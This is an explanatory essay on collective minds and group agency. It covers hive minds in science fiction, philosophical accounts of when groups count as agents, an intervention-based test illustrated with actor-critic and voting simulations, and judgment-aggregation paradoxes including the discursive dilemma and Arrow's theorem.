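# Collective minds: whether they can have coherent goals, and how their weaknesses differ from those of individual minds

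## What collective minds and borganisms are

A collective mind is a system whose thinking happens in many linked parts, each of which could act or think on its own. The usual real examples are insect colonies, companies, governments and networks of AI programs. Fictional examples include human or alien brains joined by radio or telepathy. "Collective" is the general word for all of them.

Collectives solve problems. A firm works out what to charge and which factory to close. Ants lay a trail to food along a route that no single ant planned. Two brains connected by a cable could presumably pool what each one knows. It is harder to say whether any of these systems wants something. People talk as if they do, for example when they say that a company is after market share or a country wants a port. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats such statements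 as approximations that can still help people predict what will happen. They might also be shorthand for what a few directors or ministers want. Even if a firm does have goals of its own, they may not stay consistent from one decision to the next, because its managers disagree, its owners change and its departments have different priorities.

### Borganisms and their origin in fiction

A borganism is the extreme case of a collective. The word comes from the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* who absorb other species into a single Collective. *We, Borg*, an essay by the futurist Anders Sandberg on hive minds as a possible future for humanity, cites Morrow's (1996) definition of a borganism as an organisation of "formerly autonomous beings who have merged their individual wills" into one collectively conscious being. Morrow also uses the word for the political theory that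 recommends making such beings. Sandberg's essay is undated, but its latest references are from 1997. The word has stayed rare, and Wiktionary has a looser definition, in which the merged whole only "may" have a collective consciousness.

Sandberg calls the parts of a borganism "units". He thinks "individuals" is the wrong word for them because they have, by definition, lost their individuality, and that it doesn't suit the whole either, since a borganism can be divided. Later in the same essay, though, he says units can keep their own memories, values and personalities, and some might connect and disconnect at will, so Morrow's definition is probably best read as describing the far end of a scale.

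The idea is much older than the word. Sandberg finds a hint of it in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), and the SF Encyclopedia's *Hive Minds* entry names H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) as the first of many stories about an alien hive society. The British novelist Olaf Stapledon later worked the idea out in detail. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation for "group mind" is from his *Last and First Men* (1930).

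The passage is in that novel's eighth chapter, *The Martians*. Stapledon's Martians are cloudlets of microscopic floating particles that communicate by radiation. Most of the time each cloudlet is a separate person, but in a public crisis each becomes the mind of the whole race and perceives through all the others' senses at once. This shared mind only pools what the cloudlets perceive, think and want. Because they are nearly identical in temperament, pooling makes the mind larger without making it wise. New ideas start with individual cloudlets and reach the shared mind late.

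*Star Maker* (1937) is more hopeful. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023), a survey of such minds in science fiction, describes the book's flocks of small birds, which share one mind while they stay within about a cubic mile. Birds separated from the flock drop to minds "of very low order". Another species is a swarm of insect-like creatures whose shared mind is no more conscious of its own farming and industry than a person is of digestion, which leaves it free for invention and exploration. The planetary minds rank above these. Each inhabitant of such a planet is part of its mind but remains a person, and the planetary minds together make up galactic ones.

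### Natural comparisons, and a matter of degree

Sandberg argues that nature already contains things like borganisms, and he gives three.

- **Insect hives.** The insects work for the colony with little regard for themselves. Some writers deny that a hive has a collective mind, and Sandberg answers that all these species communicate by chemical signals. An ant colony's scent trails can pass for a shared map, stored in the ground instead of in any ant's head.
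- **Multicellular bodies.** Single cells once lived alone. In a body they exchange chemical signals, some of them join their interiors through small channels, and they specialise to the point where certain skin cells die on schedule to form a protective layer. Sandberg takes from this that units need not be equal or alike.
- **The human brain.** Its parts can work independently, but they are so closely tied that nobody normally notices the divisions. They show up when surgeons cut the connection between the two hemispheres: most of the time the patient seems unchanged, and now and then the two sides come into conflict. So a borganism might be unaware of the units that make it up.

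None of the three quite fits Morrow's definition. Brain hemispheres were never autonomous beings, and nobody has shown that a hive is conscious. The comparisons do support the weaker claim that close communication can turn many living parts into something that behaves as one.

Sandberg concludes that borganisation comes in degrees, depending on how closely the units communicate. At the low end, people tell each other what they intend to do. With more bandwidth (more information passing between units in a given time), they could also share the reasons behind their intentions, and then the whole chain of thought that leads to a decision. At the high end, the units are so fully connected that they form a single neural network. He leaves open whether there is a threshold along the way. In a mailing-list post, Sandberg (1997) describes the same continuum and adds that complete unity may not be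 best, since broadcasting every thought to every unit would waste capacity. He suggests that existing organisations and states might count as simple, low-bandwidth borganisms. He also expects borganisms to have weaknesses of their own, including groupthink and units that exploit the rest.

The scale measures how tightly the parts are joined, not whether the whole has goals. A firm sits near the bottom because its employees can communicate only through talk, email and paperwork, yet economists have had some success describing firms as pursuing profit single-mindedly. Stapledon's Martians sit near the top, but they never manage to define the one thing they pursue together, the advancement of their shared mind.

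### Four meanings of "collective mind"

Much confusion in this area comes from running together four properties that a group can have separately.

Collective intelligence is about performance. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, uses a definition that goes back to Woolley and colleagues (2010): if *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what member *i* produces alone on task *x*, and *g* is what the group produces, the group is collectively intelligent when

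*g* > max *f*ᵢ(*x*),

that is, when the group's result is better than the best member's. Groups often fail this test. Sandberg cites psychological research in which groups did well on complex problems that they could divide up, but did no better than their most gifted member on simple, indivisible problems where everyone recognises the answer once somebody proposes it.

In distributed cognition, a thinking process runs across several people, or people and their tools, and the result depends on how they interact. Matthews suggests distinguishing this from simply adding up the members' contributions by checking whether the process breaks down if someone takes the group apart, or removes or swaps members, and whether the parts help or inhibit one another.

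A group agent is a collective that acts on its own beliefs and goals, which go beyond those of its individual members.

Collective consciousness means that the collective has subjective experience of its own, in addition to the experiences of its members.

High performance does not bring the other properties with it. Three people guess the weight of an ox that weighs 500 kg. They say 460, 510 and 545, and a clerk takes the average, which is 505. The group is off by 5 kg and its best member by 10, so the group wins. But all the estimating took place in separate heads. The guessers never influenced one another, and the clerk could replace any of them with another of equal skill without disturbing anything. This is collective intelligence, at least by the bare inequality, with hardly any distributed cognition. (*Superminds Test* applies a stricter version that excludes fixed procedures such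 as the clerk's. It also treats agents that never read each other's output as no more than so many separate agents.)

A group can perform a task without being an agent itself. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), the philosopher Christian List distinguishes joint action from group agency with the example of two people carrying a piano downstairs. Neither could do it alone, and they have to coordinate at every step. But each intends that they get the piano down together, and those two intentions explain everything that happens, so there is no need to treat the pair as a third agent with its own beliefs and desires.

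Whether groups can be conscious is more contested. List points out that people can sensibly ask what the FBI is aware of in an investigation, meaning which information it holds, can retrieve and can act on. It may well hold more information than any of its agents does. List accepts that groups can have this kind of awareness, which depends on how a system functions. Whether the FBI feels anything is a separate question, and he tentatively argues that it does not. On that view, a corporation resembles what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing. *What it might be like to be a group agent* also makes this comparison. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Even if he is right, an organisation's success at its work would not be enough to prove that it is conscious.

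A group can also have a shared goal or consciousness without being more capable than its members. A committee, for example, can have a clear goal and pursue it less competently than its most capable member would alone. Stapledon's Martians have a vivid shared consciousness that is in many ways less intelligent than their individual minds.

### Agents, goals and coherence

Whether a collective wants something consistently is a question about group agency. List first defines agents in general, then asks which groups qualify. On his definition, an agent is a system that has beliefs, which represent how the world is, and desires or goals, which represent how it would like the world to be, and that can act on the world to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. A retailer that expects demand to rise, aims at higher profit and therefore builds a warehouse is an agent in this sense. The shoppers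 who happen to be in a supermarket at one moment are not, because nothing organises them into a system that could hold a belief or a goal. The definition doesn't require a biological body or feelings, so robots can qualify, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same theory to companies staffed entirely by AI agents.

The definition is broad enough that even a thermostat arguably meets it, with a "belief" about the temperature, a "desire" for 20 degrees and control of the heating. List replies that describing a thermostat this way adds little, since a simple mechanical explanation is enough.

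Economists and decision theorists describe goals with a utility function, a rule *U* that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent that fits the description picks the action with the highest expected utility, which for an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*),

the utility of each outcome *o* multiplied by its probability if the agent does *a*, summed over all outcomes. Say a firm assigns 10 to a successful launch, 0 to a failed one and 4 to keeping its old product. If the launch has an even chance of success its expected utility is 5, and the firm should launch. At a one-in-three chance the figure falls to about 3.3 and it should stay put. The firm need not have these numbers written down anywhere. It is enough that its choices come out as if it did.

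That "as if" makes it easy to find agents everywhere. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything maximises a constant utility function. If every outcome has a utility of 7, a rock maximises utility whatever it does. This description fits any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the rock will do. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in at least some other circumstances. A claim that a firm or a colony has goals is useful when it rules out some behaviour.

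Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, uses "coherence" loosely to mean that an agent should not act in ways that undermine itself. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants the respect of friends. These goals conflict, but that is fine as long as the guest weighs them in a fairly stable way. A guest who holds back to protect their reputation, then a minute later sacrifices it for a third plate, achieves neither goal. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree. He thinks substantial incoherence is normal in people and becomes more dangerous as the machinery for pursuing goals gets more complex. It would be odd to require firms or colonies to be more coherent than people before granting that they have goals.

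An agent can be incoherent at a single moment. It may have two goals that cannot both be achieved, such as closing a plant and keeping everyone in it employed there. Or its preferences may be circular. If a firm prefers Leeds to York as a site, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, then whichever site it picks, it prefers another. No utility function fits these preferences, because Leeds would need a higher number than York, York than Hull, and Hull than Leeds.

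Coherence over time is a separate requirement. On Monday the firm ranks Leeds first, York second and Hull third. On Thursday, with no new information, it reverses the ranking and abandons the foundations it has started to dig. Each ranking is coherent on its own, but a goal that drifts or reverses by itself is not coherent over time. If the firm changed its plan because it learned that the ground floods, it would still be pursuing the same goal with updated beliefs. Stable preferences can also be incoherent, since an organisation can keep the same circular preferences for decades.

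Collectives can drift in a way that individuals mostly can't, because their members come and go. A board that replaces a third of its directors each year can be consistent at every meeting and still reverse its policy within a decade, even if no director changes their mind.

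## When a group counts as an agent

To say that a board has reversed its policy assumes that the policy belonged to the board, and not only to the directors who happened to sit on it. List and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit defend that assumption in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their core argument is short:

1. Anything that has states representing the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both is an agent.
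2. Some organised groups meet these conditions.
3. So some groups are agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### The conditions, and the groups that might meet them

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit treat the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. The conditions are functional, meaning that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of.

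Pettit illustrates this with a robot that keeps bottles upright. Its sensors scan a table top, and when a bottle is lying on its side, the robot moves to it, grips it and stands it up. It can do this for bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and angles. This flexibility matters because an arm that always swung through the same arc might right one bottle by luck, and we could explain that without mentioning a goal.

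A hypothetical shipping company illustrates the second premise. The company adopts a forecast of rising fuel prices. The purchasing office buys fuel early, the ticket office raises fares, and a planning committee revises the forecast when the market changes. The forecast functions as a belief, even if half the managers privately think it is wrong, and the company's profit target functions as a desire.

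*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives a further argument for the second premise. List says that social scientists can't explain what some organised groups do without treating them as agents. Economists apply rational-choice models to firms, and scholars of international relations describe the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If we can't explain how something behaves without assuming it has a property, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason. The grounds are provisional because the theories may turn out to be wrong.

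This argument covers only groups that observers need to treat as agents to explain their overall behaviour. List excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, although both act together and may share intentions. He does not require members to agree, so a party whose members fight over its direction for years can still meet this condition.

Whether a group counts as an agent depends heavily on what "indispensable" means. Economists find it useful to treat a firm as a single profit-seeker, but someone with unlimited patience might be able to explain the same decisions manager by manager. List's answer is that we generally can't infer a group's view on an issue from its members' views on that issue, because a group that takes a majority vote on each question can end up contradicting itself. In extreme cases a group holds a view that none of its members share.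 This makes the manager-by-manager explanation much more complicated but not impossible, since List accepts that the members' attitudes and the way the group is organised together determine what the group thinks.

### Group agents as a kind of AI

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. An AI system and a firm both take in information from several sources, combine it, and revise their beliefs as circumstances change. Both also need to be rational as wholes to work well.

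List sees a parallel between tests for artificial intelligence and tests for agency. Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in a written conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something is an agent if observers can usefully predict it by treating it as one. List expects systems that do well on one kind of test to do well on the other. But Dennett holds that being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent, while List thinks it is only good evidence that the system has the three features an agent needs.

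The comparison is weaker on the role of people. A firm is made up of its members, so it can't act unless some of them act. After engineers build an AI system and switch it on, it may run with little human input. So the suspicion that there is nothing there except people is more natural for a firm than for an AI system.

That suspicion has legal consequences. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but in the legal proceedings nobody was held as responsible as the deaths seemed to warrant. List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility, and that similar gaps could open up when autonomous AI systems cause harm. His argument gives a reason to want the company to be an agent, but it isn't evidence that the company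 was one.

### Several agents, one outcome

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), argues that people can usually talk about groups doing things without committing themselves to the existence of group agents. The sentence "We lifted a piano" looks like "I lifted a piano", which makes "we" seem to name something beyond the individual people that does the lifting. Ludwig analyses such sentences as claims about events, and finds two readings of this one.

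Each of us did it separately:

(each *x* of us)(∃*e*)(agent(*e*, *x*) and lifting(*e*, a piano))

We did it together:

(∃*e*)(each *x* of us)(agent(*e*, *x*) and lifting(*e*, a piano))

∃*e* means "there is an event *e*", and "lifting" means only that the piano goes up, whoever causes it. On the separate reading, each person has their own lifting, while on the joint reading, every person is an agent of the same one. The two formulas differ only in the order of their opening phrases, and neither includes the group itself as the agent.

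Ludwig applies the same analysis to thinking. "We solved the crossword" means that each of us intentionally contributed to the solution. This holds even if the members have different jobs, like the players in an orchestra, or if none of them could have managed alone. He imagines a problem that takes several lifetimes to solve, in which each person devotes a whole life to it and the next picks up where the last one stopped. Since these people were never all alive at the same time, it is hard to believe that a group mind solved it.

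A formal system by Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, shows one way to write out a reduction of this kind in detail. He builds group action out of help. Let *E*ᵢφ mean that *i* brings about some result φ, and *A*ⱼφ that *j* tries to. Then *i* successfully assists *j* when

*E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼφ → φ) ∧ *A*ⱼφ,

that is, when *i* makes it the case that φ happens if *j* tries, and *j* does try. It can be true that neither of them brings about φ alone. When three people lift a piano, each one assists the other two, and those three links are enough for the group to count as having lifted it. Troquard's rules forbid using the whole group as one of the helpers, so the explanation never assumes what it sets out to explain. He differs from Ludwig on one point, since he doesn't require the group to be collectively aware of its goal.

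All of this is consistent with the view of List, who agrees that two people carrying a piano do not form a third agent. The disagreement is about what would show that some other groups do form one.

### The parity argument

Ludwig's main target is *Recognizing Group Cognition*, a 2010 paper by Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone. The paper relies on a parity principle, which it applies to several cases. Under this principle, a group is thinking when it carries out a process that people would accept as thinking if it went on in one person's head.

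- **Footpaths.** People crossing a campus prefer to walk where others have already worn down the grass. Under the right conditions the paths come close to the shortest network that connects the buildings, which is a hard mathematical problem that none of the walkers is trying to solve.
- **Colouring.** People in a network each choose a colour, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours match. One person solving this might need to plan and backtrack. Groups usually found a solution, and they were quicker when each person could see only their immediate neighbours.
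- **Guessing a number.** A computer picks a number from 51 to 100, and each player enters a number up to 50, aiming for the group's total to match. In an experiment with 106 people in 18 groups, some players came to adjust their numbers a lot after each round and others very little, and the groups improved.
- **Building a radio.** Each member of a team remembers some of the steps and knows whom to ask about the rest. The team can assemble the radio although no member knows how to do all of it.

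Ludwig rejects the footpath case because, he says, solving a problem requires someone to represent it as a problem and try to solve it. A man who happens to find a chest of treasure on a walk hasn't solved the problem of how to pay his mortgage. Ludwig says the same about ants and termites. When each insect responds to the traces that others leave, the colony can behave as if it were pursuing a goal, and this explanation is attractive because it doesn't require us to suppose that the colony really is pursuing one.

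In the other cases people do share a task, so Ludwig asks what "the same process" means. If it means only the same inputs and outputs, the principle is false, because what happens in between also matters. An enormous book of stored answers could match a person's replies without doing any thinking. If the inner details also count, then the process in the colouring task is many people changing colours until the pattern settles. Nobody solves the puzzle that way in their head, and imagining such a process inside a skull gives no one a new reason to call it thinking.

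Defenders of group minds can reply with a view between these two readings, on which the question is whether the group has states that play the roles of beliefs and goals. This requires more than matching outputs and less than copying a human brain. List and Pettit start from this functional view. Ludwig doesn't reject it, and he accepts that a group could in principle have a mind of its own. But he objects that Theiner and colleagues never specify a functional model and show that it fits their groups. He adds that a group mind would be redundant for the radio team, because the members' separate skills and the ways they prompt one another already explain how the radio gets built.

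That seems right about the radio team, but it doesn't settle the case of the shipping company, whose forecast can guide hundreds of decisions and outlast everyone who voted for it. Ludwig mentions List and Pettit's view that a group with a well-designed decision procedure can be a rational agent, but says it is not his main concern. So his argument rebuts one popular argument for group agents but not List's. The remaining dispute is whether explanations that mention only the members are always enough.

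Some critics deny the functional premise. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) attributes the strongest sustained objection to the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, who holds that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so a corporation can have them only in an "as-if" sense. On this view, even a perfectly organised firm is not an agent unless it is conscious. The bottle-righting robot presumably isn't one either, which counts heavily against the view for anyone who thinks the robot plainly has a goal.

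### A test by intervention

Jørgensen and colleagues judge whether a group is an agent by what it does rather than what it is made of. Their test compares two models. The detailed model contains every member of the group, with each member's goals and way of choosing, while the simple model replaces the group with a single goal-seeking agent. The researcher changes the detailed model, for instance by altering what the members want or what their actions lead to, and makes the corresponding change in the simple model. If the simple model still gives the right predictions, the group counts as a collective agent.

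In slightly simplified notation, the two models have to satisfy

P(τ(*V*) in *M* after *y*) = P(*V*\* in *M*\* after ω(*y*)).

*M* is the detailed model and *M*\* the simple one, *V* and *V*\* are their outcomes, and *y* is an intervention. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into the simple model's terms, and ω does the same for interventions. The researcher must therefore get the same result whether they intervene before or after simplifying. "Goal-seeking" here usually means best response, in which the agent does whatever brings it the highest expected utility, given what everyone else is doing.

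Predicting how a group will respond to an intervention is a harder test than fitting its past behaviour. A formula that matched a company's old prices could fail once a new tax changed the company's costs. A model of the company's goals is more likely to still predict its prices after the tax.

The paper's first example comes from machine learning. An actor-critic system is a program with two parts that learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts the reward it will bring. The actor's goal is to get the highest prediction, whatever the true reward is. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, whether the reward is large or small, so neither part has the goal of getting the reward itself.

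Suppose that there are two actions, which lead to state A or state B, and that the chance of a reward is 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. The first action leads to B 30% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The critic's most accurate predictions are then

first action: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

second action: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62

and the actor picks the second. If someone swaps the rewards of A and B, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to the first. In both cases the system does what a single agent that wanted the reward would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such rewards and any such effects of the actions.

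A standard method for reading incentives off a diagram, designed for systems with one agent, implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state. Yet the whole system seems to have one, since steering towards the better state brings more reward. The proof explains this mismatch and justifies redrawing the system as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 without giving an argument.

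But the proof assumes a critic that predicts as accurately as possible. The simple model has no critic, so it can't represent tampering with one. If a fault made the critic overrate the first action, the actor would follow the error and the system would no longer pursue the reward reliably. So the goal of the whole depends on its parts working properly, and the simple model is valid only for some interventions.

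### Excluding trivial agents

Since a constant utility function fits any behaviour, the test is useful only for non-trivial agents. Jørgensen and colleagues require such an agent to follow different rules, not just take different actions, in at least two settings of the rest of the system. A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but its rule stays the same. If an electrician rewired the boiler to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, whereas a person in charge of the switch would soon change the rule.

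They also prove that if every part of the supposed agent follows a fixed rule, and the simple model preserves all the information on which the agent's choice depends, then the whole, like its parts, is at most a trivial agent. For example, a hundred thermostats wired together under these conditions would not form a non-trivial agent.

Taken literally, though, their definition still includes any system that arbitrarily changes its rule whenever its surroundings change, even one with a constant utility function, because every response is a best response when all outcomes are worth the same. To exclude such systems, the definition must also require that the supposed goal narrow down what the system will do.

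### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues then use the test to measure how far a group resembles an agent. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility function

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is their own country's pollution and *Q* the world total. Citizens gain from some pollution at home, gain less from each extra unit, and suffer from the total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person.

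The detailed model computes where all the votes settle. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The interventions reduce citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 new ones. As a baseline, they always predicted the result the countries would reach without intervention.

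They compared three voting rules:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting.** Citizens report their own *a*, *b* and *d*, and a system of payments makes it in their interest to be honest. The country chooses the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility.
- **Median voting.** The country adopts the middle vote, so that as many citizens want more pollution as want less.
- **Random dictator.** A lottery selects one citizen in each country, and that person's preferences decide.

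| Voting rule | Change in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries.

Under VCG, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as the utility function in the simple model, so the country is an agent by construction, and the remaining error reflects how well the network learned. The median voting result is more informative, because the single-agent description still predicts well even though nothing in that rule adds up a utility for the country.

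Under a random dictator, each draw gives a country one clear goal, that of the dictator. The next draw may give it a different goal, and the simple model cannot predict which. Much of the error comes from this randomness, which is why the baseline also does badly. The network found no useful translation, but one may still exist.

The simulated citizens are the same throughout, so the contrast comes mainly from the voting rule. This toy model can show that the same people can form a group that is more or less like an agent depending on how they decide, but it can't show that real countries are agents. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. Every citizen has preferences of the same simple shape, the researchers picked the ranges by hand, and the citizens vote on only one issue. A real country has lobbies and rival ministries, and it decides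 about pollution while also deciding about jobs and defence. There is also no agreed level of error below which a group counts as an agent.

### A market, a mob and a jazz band

The accounts come apart on groups that are less organised than a firm.

In a food market, prices carry information about what is scarce, so they might function as beliefs. It is harder to find anything that functions as a goal, so a market probably fails List and Pettit's conditions. For Ludwig, it isn't even a joint action. Each buyer and seller is an agent of their own deal, and if the market as a whole uses food efficiently, that is like the example of the footpaths. Jørgensen and colleagues are more open, and mention buyers and sellers as a group that people might see as a collective agent despite its members' different aims. A market would pass their test if treating it as one agent with one utility function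 predicted how it reacts to taxes and shortages, though some markets have no such function.

A mob is about as unorganised as the shoppers in a supermarket, and List would presumably explain it through the individuals in it. Ludwig would say that people who break down a bakery door together are all agents of its breaking, but that people who run from a fire, each for their own safety, do nothing together. We could apply the behavioural test by barring the bakery's front door. If the crowd goes round to the back, and goes home once the baker hands out bread, then treating it as an agent that wants bread predicts its behaviour well, at least for that afternoon. If what the crowd does depends on who happens to shout first, it is more like a country with a random dictator.

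Ludwig would treat an improvising jazz band like an orchestra, even though it has no conductor, with every musician an agent of the performance. List would probably call the playing a joint action too. The band would have a better claim to be an agent if it also had a settled way of deciding which bookings to accept and what to do with the money, and stuck to those decisions even after the drummer left.

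Jørgensen and colleagues also name a jazz ensemble as something that might intuitively count, but one of their examples shows that a shared goal isn't enough. In musical terms, a pianist and a bassist can each play a safe ending or a bold one. If both play the bold ending, it is worth 2 to each of them. If both play the safe one, it is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0. They want the same thing, but if each expects the other to play safe, then playing safe is the best response, and they can get stuck there. The pair then fails the test, because a single agent in control of both instruments would always choose the bold ending. If each musician instead correctly assumes that the other will follow, both play the bold ending and the pair passes. Musicians who have played together for years may well have more of that confidence in each other than two strangers at a jam session.

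## Why voting can make a group of consistent members inconsistent

List's case for group agents relies on the claim that a group can contradict itself if it takes a majority vote on every question. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

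| | Was there a contract? | Was it broken? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but their majority votes give the court inconsistent findings: there was a contract, the defendant broke it, and the defendant is not liable. This happens because a different majority accepts each premise, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

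The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in the 1980s. They focused on how the court reaches opposite verdicts depending on whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a more general problem, the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions can turn consistent individual views into an inconsistent collective view. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, insists that the two problems are separate and traces most of the later theory to the dilemma.

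In the simplest case the contradiction is fairly rare. Each judge can hold four consistent views (contract or no contract, breach or no breach), so three judges can combine their views in 64 ways, and only 6 of these produce a contradiction. Voting on unconnected yes-or-no questions cannot produce one. According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), contradictions become possible when the questions involve three or more statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped. "There was a contract", "it was broken" and "the defendant is not liable" are three such statements.

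### Why other voting rules fail too

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Take a group of at least two people who have to judge two separate claims, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. No aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational in the sense of the last condition below.
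- **Anonymity.** If members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the result stays the same. No member's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are always complete (for every claim, it accepts either the claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts).

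The example of the three judges shows why these conditions clash. Let P be "there was a contract" and Q be "it was broken", so that "not liable" means "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the court to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected "not both". But "P and Q" implies P, which the court has also rejected.

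The same argument covers larger courts with an odd number of judges. We add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, so each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims. With an even number of judges, we can arrange a tie between "P and Q" and its negation, and the rule must again treat them alike. Since the proof doesn't assume majority voting, it also rules out requiring two-thirds or unanimous support, and even letting minorities win.

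List reports a theorem by Pauly and van Hees (2006) that dropping anonymity alone leaves only dictatorships, in which one fixed member's judgments always become the group's. The court example shows why. Suppose that Judges 1 and 3 together can make the court accept a claim, and so can Judges 2 and 3. The court then accepts both premises, so it must accept liability, which only Judge 3 supports. Systematicity then implies that Judge 3 alone can make the court accept any claim. In a larger group, repeating this reasoning shrinks the set of people who can decide an issue to one person.

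### Circular rankings

Voting can cause the same trouble when members rank options instead of judging claims. A firm that prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds looks irrational, but its board may consist entirely of sensible people. Suppose that the three directors rank the sites as follows, best first:

- Director 1: Leeds, York, Hull
- Director 2: York, Hull, Leeds
- Director 3: Hull, Leeds, York

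Directors 1 and 3 prefer Leeds to York, Directors 1 and 2 prefer York to Hull, and Directors 2 and 3 prefer Hull to Leeds. Every site loses to another by two votes to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

A board like this can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose the firm owns the York site, and a dealer offers Leeds in exchange for York plus £10,000. If Directors 1 and 3 think the improvement is worth the fee, they outvote Director 2. The dealer then offers Hull for Leeds plus £10,000, and Directors 2 and 3 accept. Finally, the dealer offers York for Hull plus £10,000, and Directors 1 and 2 accept. The firm has its old site back and is £30,000 poorer, which all three directors consider worse than where they started, although none of them would have made all three trades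 if deciding alone.

The trick only works if the board votes on each offer in isolation. Directors who expected the later offers could refuse the first one. The board could also decide never to pay to reopen a choice, but then the firm's site would depend on which one it happened to own first.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this problem, too, goes beyond majority voting. If there are more than two options, no procedure for combining a finite number of people's rankings meets all of these conditions:

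- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. This is the standard form of the Pareto condition.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
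- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except social ordering. Repairing this failure leads towards dictatorship, as the directors' example shows. If the board follows the majority in putting Leeds above York and York above Hull, it must also put Leeds above Hull to avoid a cycle. Only Director 1 prefers Leeds to Hull, so Director 1 must be able to overrule the other two on that pair. A full proof uses the Pareto and independence conditions to extend this power to every pair, and repeats the argument for larger groups.

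Independence is probably the easiest condition to give up. The Borda count does so by ranking options by points. With three sites, a director's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Suppose three directors rank Leeds first, York second and Hull last, and two others rank York first, Leeds second and Hull last. Leeds wins by 8 points to 7. If the two York supporters falsely put Leeds last, Leeds drops to 6 and York wins with 7. Each director still ranks Leeds and York in the same order as before, but the group's ranking of the two has reversed. The Borda count therefore always produces a ranking, but members can gain by lying about their preferences. Arrow's procedures also ignore how strongly people feel, which a group could take into account by adding up its members' utilities.

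### Ways out, and what they cost

The court can vote on the premises and deduce the verdict from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. This gives up systematicity, because the judges' opinions on the verdict no longer count.

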